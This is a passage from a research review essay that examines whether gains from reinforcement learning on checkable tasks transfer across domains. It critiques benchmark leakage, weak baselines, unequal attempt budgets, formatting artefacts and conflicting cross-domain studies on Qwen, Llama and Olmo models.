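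The study's weak point is how it identifies leaked questions. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but that would also include questions the model had learned to solve or to format properly. The grouping is also unreliable, since the base model scores 78% on the MATH-500 questions that it supposedly gets wrong. If 78% is the starting point, restoring the layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added.

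Yan and colleagues count MinervaMath as contaminated, and restoring the layers had its largest effect on that benchmark. Yet in the probe by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the benchmark's 272 questions when given 60% of the text. Either the model has memorized MinervaMath in a form the probe does not detect, or these layers do something besides retrieving leaked answers.

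A more selective experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect. Yan and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal activity and, whenever it flagged a question, turned down the 50 neurons most associated with leakage. The detector flagged nothing on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025, but on MATH-500 it flagged 79 of the 128 questions that had gone from wrong to right. The model then got 19 of those wrong again, so about 15% of the 128 newly correct answers depended on those 50 neurons. The share that depends on memory could be much higher, because the researchers found that the shortcut is spread over other layers too.

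The newer Qwen3-8B improved substantially under incorrect rewards and could complete truncated questions, but training changed its completions less than it changed those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Copying activations produced no peak in the middle layers, and the pattern resembled that of Llama and OLMo2. Other internal measurements resembled those of the older Qwen model. The large gain despite weaker signs of memory suggests that something else also contributed.

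### Leaks that the probe cannot detect

A high completion rate is good evidence that a model has seen a test, but a low rate doesn't rule it out, because further training can hide the signs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base and the finished chat model Qwen3-14B both solved 74.0% of MATH-500 when given the full text of the questions. When given 60% of the text, the base model completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, and the chat model only 7.4%. The chat model may have lost the wording of the questions but kept the solutions.

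The probe also depends on a question's exact wording. A model trained on the 2²⁴ question in Chinese, or on a version that asks about 3²⁴, could learn everything it needs to answer the original, but we wouldn't expect it to complete the English sentence word for word. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can miss overlap in meaning. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other ways a test can reach a model after developers have deleted the exact questions, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data.

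Measuring this kind of leakage requires the training data, which Alibaba does not publish but the Allen Institute for AI does for its model Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data for semantic duplicates. They define these as training items that differ in wording from a test item but share its underlying task, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one problem in the programming test MBPP is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did this with different code.

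They converted every item to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the closest training items for each test item, and used an LLM to judge which were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters removed few of them. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

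Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates. But it also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, and with 100 candidates for each test item, even a small error rate can produce a false match for most items. They rechecked the accepted pairs with a stronger model, and the CodeForces figure depends heavily on this recheck. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. But MBPP consists of elementary exercises, and any large collection of code will contain a function that flattens a list. Whether that counts as leakage or as learning to program depends partly on how leakage is defined.

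Such duplicates matter to a transfer study only if they raise scores, so the team trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test and measured it on both halves. They used ordinary training on worked examples, without reinforcement learning. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 86–88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Training on items that were only similar to the test had almost no effect. Accuracy also stayed flat on a related test of detective stories, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it, so the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

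The model gets better at the test, including questions it wasn't trained on, but not at the wider skill. They call this pattern shallow generalisation. A common safeguard is to remove every leaked question and score the model on the rest, but this is less useful here because training on the leaked questions also raises the score on the remaining ones.

The effect persisted at a lower rate of duplication. The team included four reworded duplicates of each chosen question in 10,000 training examples, a rate estimated from the MBPP search. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without duplicates. The rate is realistic for a single question, but the team duplicated 125 questions at once, so duplicates from one test made up 5% of the training data.

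### Leaks during reinforcement learning

So far the leaks have mostly come from earlier training, but the RLVR problems can also include test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's instruct model. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

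A leak of this kind is hard to find without access to the training data. Many detectors check whether a model gives a text unusually high probability, because ordinary training raises the probability of the texts it uses. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), these detectors work for pretraining and for training on worked examples but become unreliable after reinforcement learning. RLVR reinforces answers the model writes itself, so it can use a question hundreds of times without directly raising the probability of the question's text or of any reference solution. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers to its training questions less varied, so the paper proposes measuring the model's uncertainty at each token instead, which requires only the model's outputs.

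*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) detects contaminated questions from the model's internal representations, which requires access to its weights. The researchers found that on contaminated questions these representations change more when the input changes slightly and are concentrated in fewer directions, and that the differences build up from layer to layer. Their detector outperformed existing ones that use only outputs. Both methods are designed to detect questions used in reinforcement learning, so neither establishes how much of MATH-500 a Qwen model remembers from pretraining.

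### How leakage distorts transfer

Leakage can inflate the measured gain even when the model had already seen the test before RLVR, because training can make stored answers easier to retrieve. The MATH-500 results suggest that this happens. Leakage would cancel out of a before-and-after comparison only if the model recalled the answers equally well both times.

A transfer study compares gains on two tests, and they may have leaked to different degrees. Suppose training on mathematics really improves a model by 8 points on mathematics and 4 points on programming, so that half the improvement carries over. Suppose also that, when a test has leaked, better recall adds another 12 points:

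| Leaked test | Mathematics gain | Programming gain | Apparent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Mathematics only | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Programming only | 8 | 16 | 200% |
| Both | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The same real effect looks like narrow learning in the second row and very broad learning in the third. Equal leakage doesn't restore the true figure either. If the base model already recalls most of the programming answers, a ceiling effect can also hide a real improvement.

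A leak from one test can also raise scores on another. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of MBPP, its score on HumanEval, the programming test Yin and colleagues used, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact duplicates lowered the score to 49.2%, so the result is noisy, and some of the rise may be real programming skill. But a study that treated HumanEval as an independent check on MBPP would have reported the 12-point rise as transfer, even though the model had been deliberately trained on reworded test questions.

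These problems could affect the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, completes 21.8% of MATH-500 questions exactly when given 60% of their text, so some of its 8-point gain on that test may be recall. Nobody outside Alibaba can search the model's training data for HumanEval problems, but earlier studies cited by Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of them in widely used open collections. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the 24-point programming gain contains more or less recall than the mathematics gain.

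## How far do weak baselines and unequal budgets inflate gains?

A measured gain can be wrong even on a clean test. If a researcher measures the base model ten points too low, the gain comes out ten points too high. The trained and untrained models may also get different numbers of attempts, or hit a length limit or leave questions blank at different rates.

### The starting score

The post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) covers seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. It compares each paper's score for the untrained model with the score from Qwen's official release or a standardised evaluation. In most of the seven, the paper's score was much lower. In several, even the trained model scored below the official or standardised score for the untrained one.

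*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The critique instead uses 64.3%, from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu worked on both the critique and that study, but two other papers report similar figures, with 64.8% in the Absolute Zero paper and 63.6% in the SimpleRL-Zoo paper. Tu and colleagues measured 67.7% on MATH. Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% when they gave the model the bare question and always took the most probable next token.

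The table subtracts four of these starting scores from the final scores that Shao and colleagues report:

| Starting score | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards | Gain, format rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% (Shao and colleagues) | 29.1 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| 64.3% (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 14.2 | 6.5 | −1.1 |
| 67.7% (Tu and colleagues) | 10.8 | 3.1 | −4.5 |
| 72.2% (Wu and colleagues) | 6.3 | −1.4 | −9.0 |

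The last three rows are rough because the starting and final scores come from different set-ups. A reader of the LessWrong version of the post objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to the trained models' scores as well, leaving the gains unchanged. The authors agreed that retesting every model in one set-up would be better, but they knew of no released weights for the trained models. The reader concluded that the seven papers give too little evidence for their claims, which is fairer than calling the claims false.

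Correct rewards beat random rewards by 7.7 points in every row. Both runs started from the same model, and Shao and colleagues tested them the same way, so an error in the baseline cancels out.

Wu and colleagues avoided the mismatch by repeating the training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* they trace the low starting score to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Qwen's chat models were trained with this template, but according to Wu and colleagues the base models were not, and using it sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A base model trained with the template therefore starts from a lowered score, and part of what it learns is to handle the template. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only returned it to the score it already reached without the template. The chat version of the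 model, which had already been trained with the template, gained little from spurious rewards.

The model is sensitive to other changes in the prompt too. In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B with lorem ipsum filler text. Its MATH-500 score rose by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as it had after 300 steps of training on random rewards. The filler also scored higher than every serious prompt the team tried. The team reports that its results on rewards hold across several prompts, which makes it less likely that one unlucky prompt produced them all. But the model's real starting score is hard to know when meaningless text can change it by 19 points.

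Another of the seven papers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. According to a summary of the critique, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the paper reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, and the critics attributed the low starting score to an unsuitable sampling setting. Tu and colleagues measured this base model at 66.7% on MATH, which would reduce the gain from about 38 points to about 7. The summary also describes a paper that rewarded a model for being confident. Its base model did badly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because it did not follow the required answer format. With the more usual format, it beat the trained model.

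Some of these comparisons give the base model a few examples in its prompt but the trained model none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which takes no effort.

### A format learned in one subject and tested in another

Gains from fixing format errors can easily look like transfer, because stating answers in a form the grader can read helps in any subject. Suppose a base model can work out 60% of the answers on a chemistry test but puts only 70% of those in readable form, so it scores 42%. If training on mathematics raises the readable share to 98% without teaching the model any chemistry, its score rises to 59%.

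This false transfer depends on the two domains sharing a format. If the chemistry test uses the same template and answer box as the mathematics training, the model applies the formatting it learned there. If the base model already answered chemistry questions in a form the grader could read, there are no formatting errors to fix and the score doesn't change. A researcher might then conclude that mathematics training transfers to some subjects and not to others, when the tests differ only in their answer format.

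Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, report a case of this and partly explain it themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false theorems. Each problem is a theorem with one of its conditions removed. The model must name an object that meets the remaining conditions but violates the conclusion, and a Python program written for that theorem checks the object. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 examples and then trained with GRPO. Zouak and colleagues tested it on ordinary mathematics at each stage, always with the same prompt:

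| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% |

They acknowledge that the model initially scored 13% largely because it did not follow the answer template, which it learned in the imitation stage. The 52-point rise on MATH-500 therefore can't be strong evidence that learning to refute theorems improves mathematical reasoning in general, though they list it among their strongest. In standardised tests by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 84.3% on MATH with no extra training, well above the 65% it reached here after both stages.

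Some of the untrained model's MATH-500 answers may be missing because it ran out of tokens, rather than because of their format. On a separate test, where it had to say whether a theorem was true, it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 62% of the items.

Zouak and colleagues treat GSM8K as the cleaner test because the base model already formatted its answers correctly there. Imitation did not raise the GSM8K score, while RLVR raised it by about 5 points over the untrained model, which is much better evidence of transfer. However, the untrained model scored 83%, and some of the 17% it missed may not have been reasoning errors. If a third of those were unfinished or unreadable answers, fixing them would account for the whole rise. The study also had no random-reward run to show how much any training of this length would have added.

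This case also shows that giving both models the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are most accurate with their own chat template, and note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. A shared prompt will therefore often suit the trained model better.

### More attempts from the same model

If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

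pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@8 is 57%. A paper that compared the trained model's pass@8 with the base model's pass@1 would report a 47-point gain even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the RLVR model but give the base model one or five attempts. The extra points come from sampling more answers, and a user who doesn't know the right answer can't pick it out of eight.

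Extra attempts raise some scores but not others. Avg@32, the average accuracy over 32 single attempts, has the same expected value as pass@1 but varies less from run to run. Maj@k, which scores the most common answer among k attempts, is usually higher than pass@1. Papers often call all of these "accuracy", so two scores can look comparable when they measure different things.

Giving the trained model more attempts than the base model would produce false transfer in any domain tested that way, including domains unrelated to the training. The size of the false gain would depend on how hard the questions are. If the trained model gets eight attempts to the base model's one, the false gain is about 7 points on questions the model solves 1% of the time, 47 points at 10%, and 10 points at 90%. Skills would therefore seem to transfer best to tests on which the base model sometimes succeeds, however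 little those tests resemble the training problems.

To see how well published scores hold up, Tu and colleagues retested released models with one verifier, one family of prompts and the average of 32 single attempts. The table shows their results on AIME 2024, along with their measurement of the model each team started from:

| Model | Reported score | Measured score | Starting model, measured | Measured gain |
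|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.70 | 30.94 | 31.15 | −0.21 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.33 | 31.46 | 31.15 | +0.31 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.10 | 38.54 | 31.15 | +7.39 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00 | 51.56 | 15.62 | +35.94 |

The first three models all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a larger model's reasoning. Open-RS3 scored almost 16 points below its reported figure, and its gain over the starting model disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues got a similar score for it, 29.7%, in their own tests. DAPO-Qwen-32B started from a base model, and its gain remained. It scored 36.98% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.17% for the base model. Because that test is newer than the base model, memorization probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

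Tu and colleagues warn against treating every gap between reported and measured scores as an exaggeration, because some of the original papers used another metric or other settings. The gaps also run in both directions. One small Nemotron model scored 8.7 points below its reported figure on MinervaMath and 6.4 points above it on a set of AMC competition questions. The last column is the relevant one for a claim about training, because both scores come from the same set-up.

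Even there, models given the same number of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens. On AIME 2024, the typical answer from DAPO-Qwen-32B is 6,627 tokens long, compared with 1,165 for its base model. With the same number of tokens, the base model could make five attempts and give its most common answer. That would probably raise its score, but an increase from 16% to 52% seems unlikely.

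### Length limits, temperature and luck

Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the test settings behind 28 published reasoning models and found no common standard. DeepSeek allowed its distilled models up to 32,768 tokens per answer and averaged scores over 64 attempts, while Oat-Zero's developers allowed 3,000 tokens and made one attempt.

A token limit can create a gain when training makes answers shorter. Tu and colleagues found that the median AIME 2024 answer was 16,363 tokens long for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 9,780 for DeepScaleR, which was trained from it. A limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off more than half of the starting model's answers but fewer than half of DeepScaleR's. DeepScaleR would then score higher even if both models reasoned equally well. The same would happen in any other domain with long answers, such as competitive programming, but hardly at all on short factual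 questions. A researcher could mistake that pattern for evidence that reasoning skill transfers to hard problems in particular.

Temperature controls how often a model chooses less probable tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying it between 0 and 1 changed scores by up to 15 points. A poorly chosen temperature can lower the base model's score on every test in a study, but it may lower the trained model's scores less if that model's answers vary less. The trained model would then seem to have improved in every domain.

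Some of the variation is luck. Repeating the same test with 20 random seeds moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points for some models. Hardware also affected scores, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaging 7.3% on the team's own machines and 11.3% on rented ones with the same type of GPU. This noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it doesn't by itself make transfer look stronger. It does when a team runs many tests in other domains and highlights the scores that rose.

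These findings cast the most doubt on small gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared the improvements of several models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the spread of the base model's own scores, and every improvement fell within that spread. In a more sensitive test, they compared average accuracy question by question. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL showed real improvements on many benchmarks, but Open-RS and STILL-3 did not.

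Training that started from Qwen base models did better. Oat-Zero, LIMR and SimpleRL-Zoo produced consistent gains over their base models, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the base models without the chat template, which lowers their scores. So weak baselines can't explain all of the improvement in this group. However, the gains were often about as large as those from ordinary instruction training in Qwen's own releases, and the improvement on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025.

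### Guessing instead of leaving a blank

In the factual test by Tu and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions blank, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63 blank. Both models were about 17% accurate on shared questions.

The second model therefore gave 2,429 more answers. Tu and colleagues describe accuracy on newly attempted questions only as modest. If that accuracy was 10%, the model gained 243 correct answers and 2,186 wrong ones. Its score would rise on a benchmark that gives zero for both blanks and wrong answers, but would fall steeply if each wrong answer lost a point.

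Training a model only to imitate written-out reasoning cut blank answers from 1,136 to 102, about the same as the 103 left with reinforcement learning. The drop therefore doesn't depend on RLVR, even though a verifier that scores both blanks and mistakes as 0 doesn't penalize guessing. Accuracy on shared questions fell from 12.5% to 10.5% with imitation and 10.0% with reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter models follow the same pattern.

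Fewer blanks can also accompany a real improvement. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions blank, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. On the questions both attempted, R1's accuracy was 34.6% and V3's was 27.5%. R1's stated confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

The design of the reward affects how often a model gives up. Zouak and colleagues trained the same imitation-trained model with two different rewards. The first gave partial credit for meeting some of the theorem's conditions and deducted points for giving up. The second rewarded any proposed counterexample that violated the conclusion, even if it broke one of the theorem's conditions, and penalized giving up no more than a wrong answer. Both models disproved about half of the false theorems, but the model trained with the first reward gave up on 2% of them and the other on 10%.

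Of these artefacts, attempt inflation probably produces false transfer most widely, because a habit of always answering doesn't depend on the subject. Suppose a base model leaves 20% of a four-option medical test blank, and training on mathematics makes it guess at random on those questions. Its score rises by 5 points even though it knows no more medicine. Comparing accuracy only on questions that both models attempted would remove those 5 points.

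## What have studies across checkable domains found?

Five studies from 2025 measured how reinforcement learning in one checkable domain affects scores in others, and their main results conflict. Training on mathematics improved programming scores in some studies and had no effect on them in another. In one study, training on games raised algebra scores by more than 20 points. Weak baselines and answers that the grader could not read explain part of the conflict, but how much is unclear because none of the five studies reports a random-reward control.

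### Eighteen trained models and their bases

In the observational half of *Breaking Barriers* (posted June 2025, since revised), Hu and colleagues compared 18 published models with their base models on 16 benchmarks. Four cover mathematics, seven cover programming, and five, which they call knowledge-intensive, cover medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, pass@1 rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Thirteen of the 18 models did better in their own domains than outside them.

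Only ten models improved in their own domains, and the average in-domain gain depends on two of them, both trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models. On MBPP, a test of elementary programming, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 67.3% before training, the 7B version 0.5% and the 14B version 5.0%. The larger models can't really be that much worse at simple programs, so the two low scores probably reflect answers that the grader could not use. Hu and colleagues gave every model its default chat template, which can suit base models badly. Without those two models, the average change is −0.2 points in domain and −3.7 elsewhere, so models still do better in trained domains than in untrained ones, but they no longer improve on average in either.

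Some of the losses look just as artificial. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of judging whether a table supports a statement. Random answers would score about 50%. The same model fell from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. A model can't drop that far below chance by forgetting medicine. More likely, it learned to write answers in a form that the grader could not read outside mathematics and code. That is a defect for users, but it is weak evidence about whether reasoning transfers.

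Transfer was stronger in some directions than in others. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming, while those trained only on code gained 15.44 in mathematics and 9.49 in programming. Across all the models trained on either or both, mathematics scores rose by 11.08 points and programming scores by 5.82, but scores on knowledge tests fell by 0.27. Models trained on knowledge-intensive material, however, gained 21.40 points in mathematics and 12.16 in programming, more than in their own domain. Hu and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning, as in mathematics and code, transfers to other structured tasks but not to unstructured ones, while training on unstructured tasks helps with both mathematics and code.

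Oddly, models trained on mathematics or code gained most in the domain they hadn't trained on. Weak baselines partly explain this for the code models. The 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model, for example, rose from 11.4% to 80.1% on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The 21.40-point figure depends heavily on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which Hu and colleagues list as trained on instruction following. It rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024, and instruction-following training alone seems unlikely to explain that gain. Fin-o1-14B, a model trained on finance, fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on the same test.

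### One base model, three training sets

In the interventional half, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive problems, 40,000 of each. For the knowledge questions, the verifier matched the text of the answer. The table averages the change in score, in percentage points, over the tests in each domain. (Hu and colleagues give larger tests more weight, so their own averages differ.)

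| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

In the weighted figures, the mathematics run gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. No run made a statistically significant gain on the two domains it wasn't trained on, combined. Mathematics training raised scores on six of the seven programming tests, while code training did not help mathematics. The effects are small, though. The mathematics run's 3.7-point rise on HumanEval amounts to six more correct programs out of 164, about one standard error.

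The bottom-right cell, which matters most for the claim about unstructured domains, shows that training on knowledge questions lowered the average score on knowledge tests, even though the reward during that training rose by 71%. Most of the loss came from FinBench, a finance test, where the score fell from 52.0% to 41.4%. All three runs lowered the scores on FinBench and MedQA, and none changed the LegalBench score by more than about half a point. If training on 40,000 knowledge questions can't raise these scores, the failure of mathematics training to raise them is weak evidence that mathematical reasoning doesn't transfer to law or medicine. The base model was also close to guessing on MedQA, at 26.1%, so it may have had little medical knowledge for better reasoning to use.

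The legal and medical tests have answer keys, so even a large gain on them would have shown only transfer between checkable domains, not that the model writes better legal advice.

The result differed with another base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After mathematics training, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between the two figures is about 5 points for both base models. But mathematics training lowered scores elsewhere for only one of the two. Llama's gain outside mathematics also includes a rise on MedQA from 20.1% to 53.5%, which more likely came from training fixing the format of its answers than from the model learning medicine from mathematics problems.

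Run-to-run differences may be larger than any of these effects. Hu and colleagues ran most tests once, repeating only the small AIME and AMC sets, 16 times each. They also trained a mathematics model for two passes through the data. After one pass, the same amount of training as the main model, it scored 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.1% for the main model and 84.2% for the base model. Either the test set-up changed or two similar runs produced very different scores. Their significance test doesn't account for variation between training runs, because it treats only the test questions as a source of chance.

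Comparisons within a single run are safer, since they don't depend on the baseline. Between steps 100 and 1,200 of a mathematics run, the average mathematics score rose by another 3.0 points and the average in other domains fell by another 1.2. Longer training made this model at least slightly more specialised.

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to how similar the reasoning is across domains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks and GPT-4o label each step by type, such as planning, setting up, executing or checking. They then compared the mix of steps between domains, using a divergence that is zero for identical mixes. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. The low divergence between mathematics and code fits the transfer between them in the published models. However, the measure is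 symmetric, so it can't explain why knowledge training would help mathematics while mathematics training doesn't help with knowledge tasks.

### Gains from almost any training

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports much more optimistic results. It describes a library of more than 100 programs that generate new problems and check the answers, which the researchers used to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time. After training on algorithmic tasks, such as search and step-by-step procedures, the model gained 29.1 points in algebra and 22.3 in geometry. The test problems were newly generated, so the model cannot have memorised them.

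Scores in six of the test categories rose after two different kinds of training, which makes it possible to see how much the source mattered:

| Tested on | Before training | Gain from one source | Gain from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 (algebra) | +15.6 (algorithmic) |
| Cognition | 11.6% | +13.3 (logic) | +13.1 (games) |
| Algebra | 23.8% | +29.1 (algorithmic) | +21.8 (games) |
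| Algorithmic | 13.5% | +7.2 (algebra) | +2.9 (logic) |
| Graphs | 19.8% | +9.1 (logic) | +2.7 (games) |
| Geometry | 0.8% | +22.3 (algorithmic) | +6.0 (games) |

In the first two rows, the source made almost no difference. Games training taught the model very little about games, raising accuracy on held-out games from 0% to 3.3% in a separate experiment, yet it raised algebra by 21.8 points. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carries over to algebra. Another possible explanation is that any of these runs teaches the model to finish its answers and state them properly. Every run added a bonus of 0.2 for correct formatting to the reward of 1.0 for a correct answer. The evaluation scores leave out the bonus, but proper formatting can still raise them because it lets the checker recognize more of the correct answers.

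Games training can therefore serve as a rough substitute for a run with uninformative rewards. Algorithmic training added about 7 points in algebra and 16 in geometry compared with games training, instead of 29 and 22. The smaller figures are better evidence that something specific transferred, but games rewards do contain some information, so the true contribution of algorithmic training could be larger. Stojanovski and colleagues report three runs per evaluation, though it is unclear whether they repeated the training or only the test.

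They also trained two models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on established benchmarks. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 45.1% to 46.2%, which is within the noise. On GSM8K, both models gained half a point. The random-reward experiments also found gains on Qwen and little on other families. The difference between the models on MATH could mean that Qwen learned more, had more unused ability, or remembered more of the benchmark.

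Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied a wider range of domains. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B base models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on other domains raised scores in mathematics, code and science, but logic, simulation and table scores improved little without training in the domain itself. Training on other domains also raised scores more on easier tests, such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, than on harder ones, such as AIME 2024.

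Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that the base models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so reinforcement learning on almost anything can bring that knowledge out. They note that this agrees with the finding that spurious rewards raise mathematics scores.

This could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a base model can solve 70% of mathematics problems and 10% of logic puzzles, but in both domains it finishes and clearly states only 70% of its correct solutions. It scores 49% in mathematics and 7% in logic. Now suppose training on tables raises the share it finishes and clearly states to 95% and teaches nothing else. Its scores rise to 66.5% in mathematics and 9.5% in logic. Training on tables appears to transfer strongly to mathematics and hardly at all to logic, although it changed the model in the same way in both domains. In this example, the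 gain depends on how many problems the model could already solve in the target domain, not on the source domain.

Better recall of leaked tests would produce a similar pattern, since MATH-500 and HumanEval are public and the logic puzzles are newly generated. These explanations are hard to separate with Qwen, whose training data is private, and easier to separate with models whose training history is known.

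Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out formatting as a confound by training each model until its scores levelled off, so that it would have finished learning to follow instructions. But they measured gains from the base model, so the gains still include any improvement from learning to follow instructions. Their 32B results are better evidence, because that base model follows instructions better from the start and its pattern of transfer was very similar. They also tested each model every ten steps and kept the checkpoint with the best average on the test tasks. This favours the trained models, since a base model has only one checkpoint.

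For logic, they argue that reinforcement learning is more likely to teach new skills. Their 7B model trained on all six domains scored 39.4% on a new set of zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Three other 7B models, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored between 0.07% and 1.0%. The puzzles are scored with partial credit, so even a grid filled in at random should earn something. Scores that close to zero suggest the other models rarely produced a readable grid. The pass@k results have the same weakness. With enough attempts, the 7B base model caught up with the trained one on AIME 2024 but not on zebra puzzles, and extra attempts don't help a model that never uses the required format.

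### When mathematics leaves programming unchanged

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found almost no transfer out of mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each configuration three times. Scores improved on mathematics tests outside the training set but stayed nearly flat at every model size on HumanEval and SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level subjects. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, most clearly the 14B ones. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that intensive mathematics training may interfere with other kinds of reasoning.

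This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that HumanEval scores in the same model family improved readily with training outside programming. The choice of problems may explain much of the difference. Tan and colleagues used the math problems from Guru, after Cheng and colleagues had removed many of the easy ones. To test the effect of that filtering, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on the full set of math problems and on the filtered set. Training on the filtered set gave a higher score on AIME 2024 (21.7% versus 15.8%) but a lower one on HumanEval (73.1% versus 82.3%), where accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps.

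The measurements differ too. Tan and colleagues gave every domain its own prompt, and the one for programming asks for a complete Python solution with all its imports. That guidance probably reduced the untrained model's formatting errors, leaving fewer for mathematics training to fix. They also plotted scores throughout training, while Cheng and colleagues reported the best accuracy within 200 steps, which would hide a later fall. But Tan and colleagues used only 200 questions each for SuperGPQA and zebra puzzles, and 164 for HumanEval, so a real gain of 2 or 3 points could look like no change.

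Yin and colleagues (2026) measured a 24-point gain on HumanEval after mathematics training, but training on chat prompts raised the score almost as much, so the result does not settle whether mathematics transfers to code. Across studies of models built on Qwen, the measured effect of mathematics training on HumanEval ranges from about zero to 24 points, depending on the base model, the difficulty of the problems, the prompt and the checkpoint.

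### Reinforcement learning or imitation

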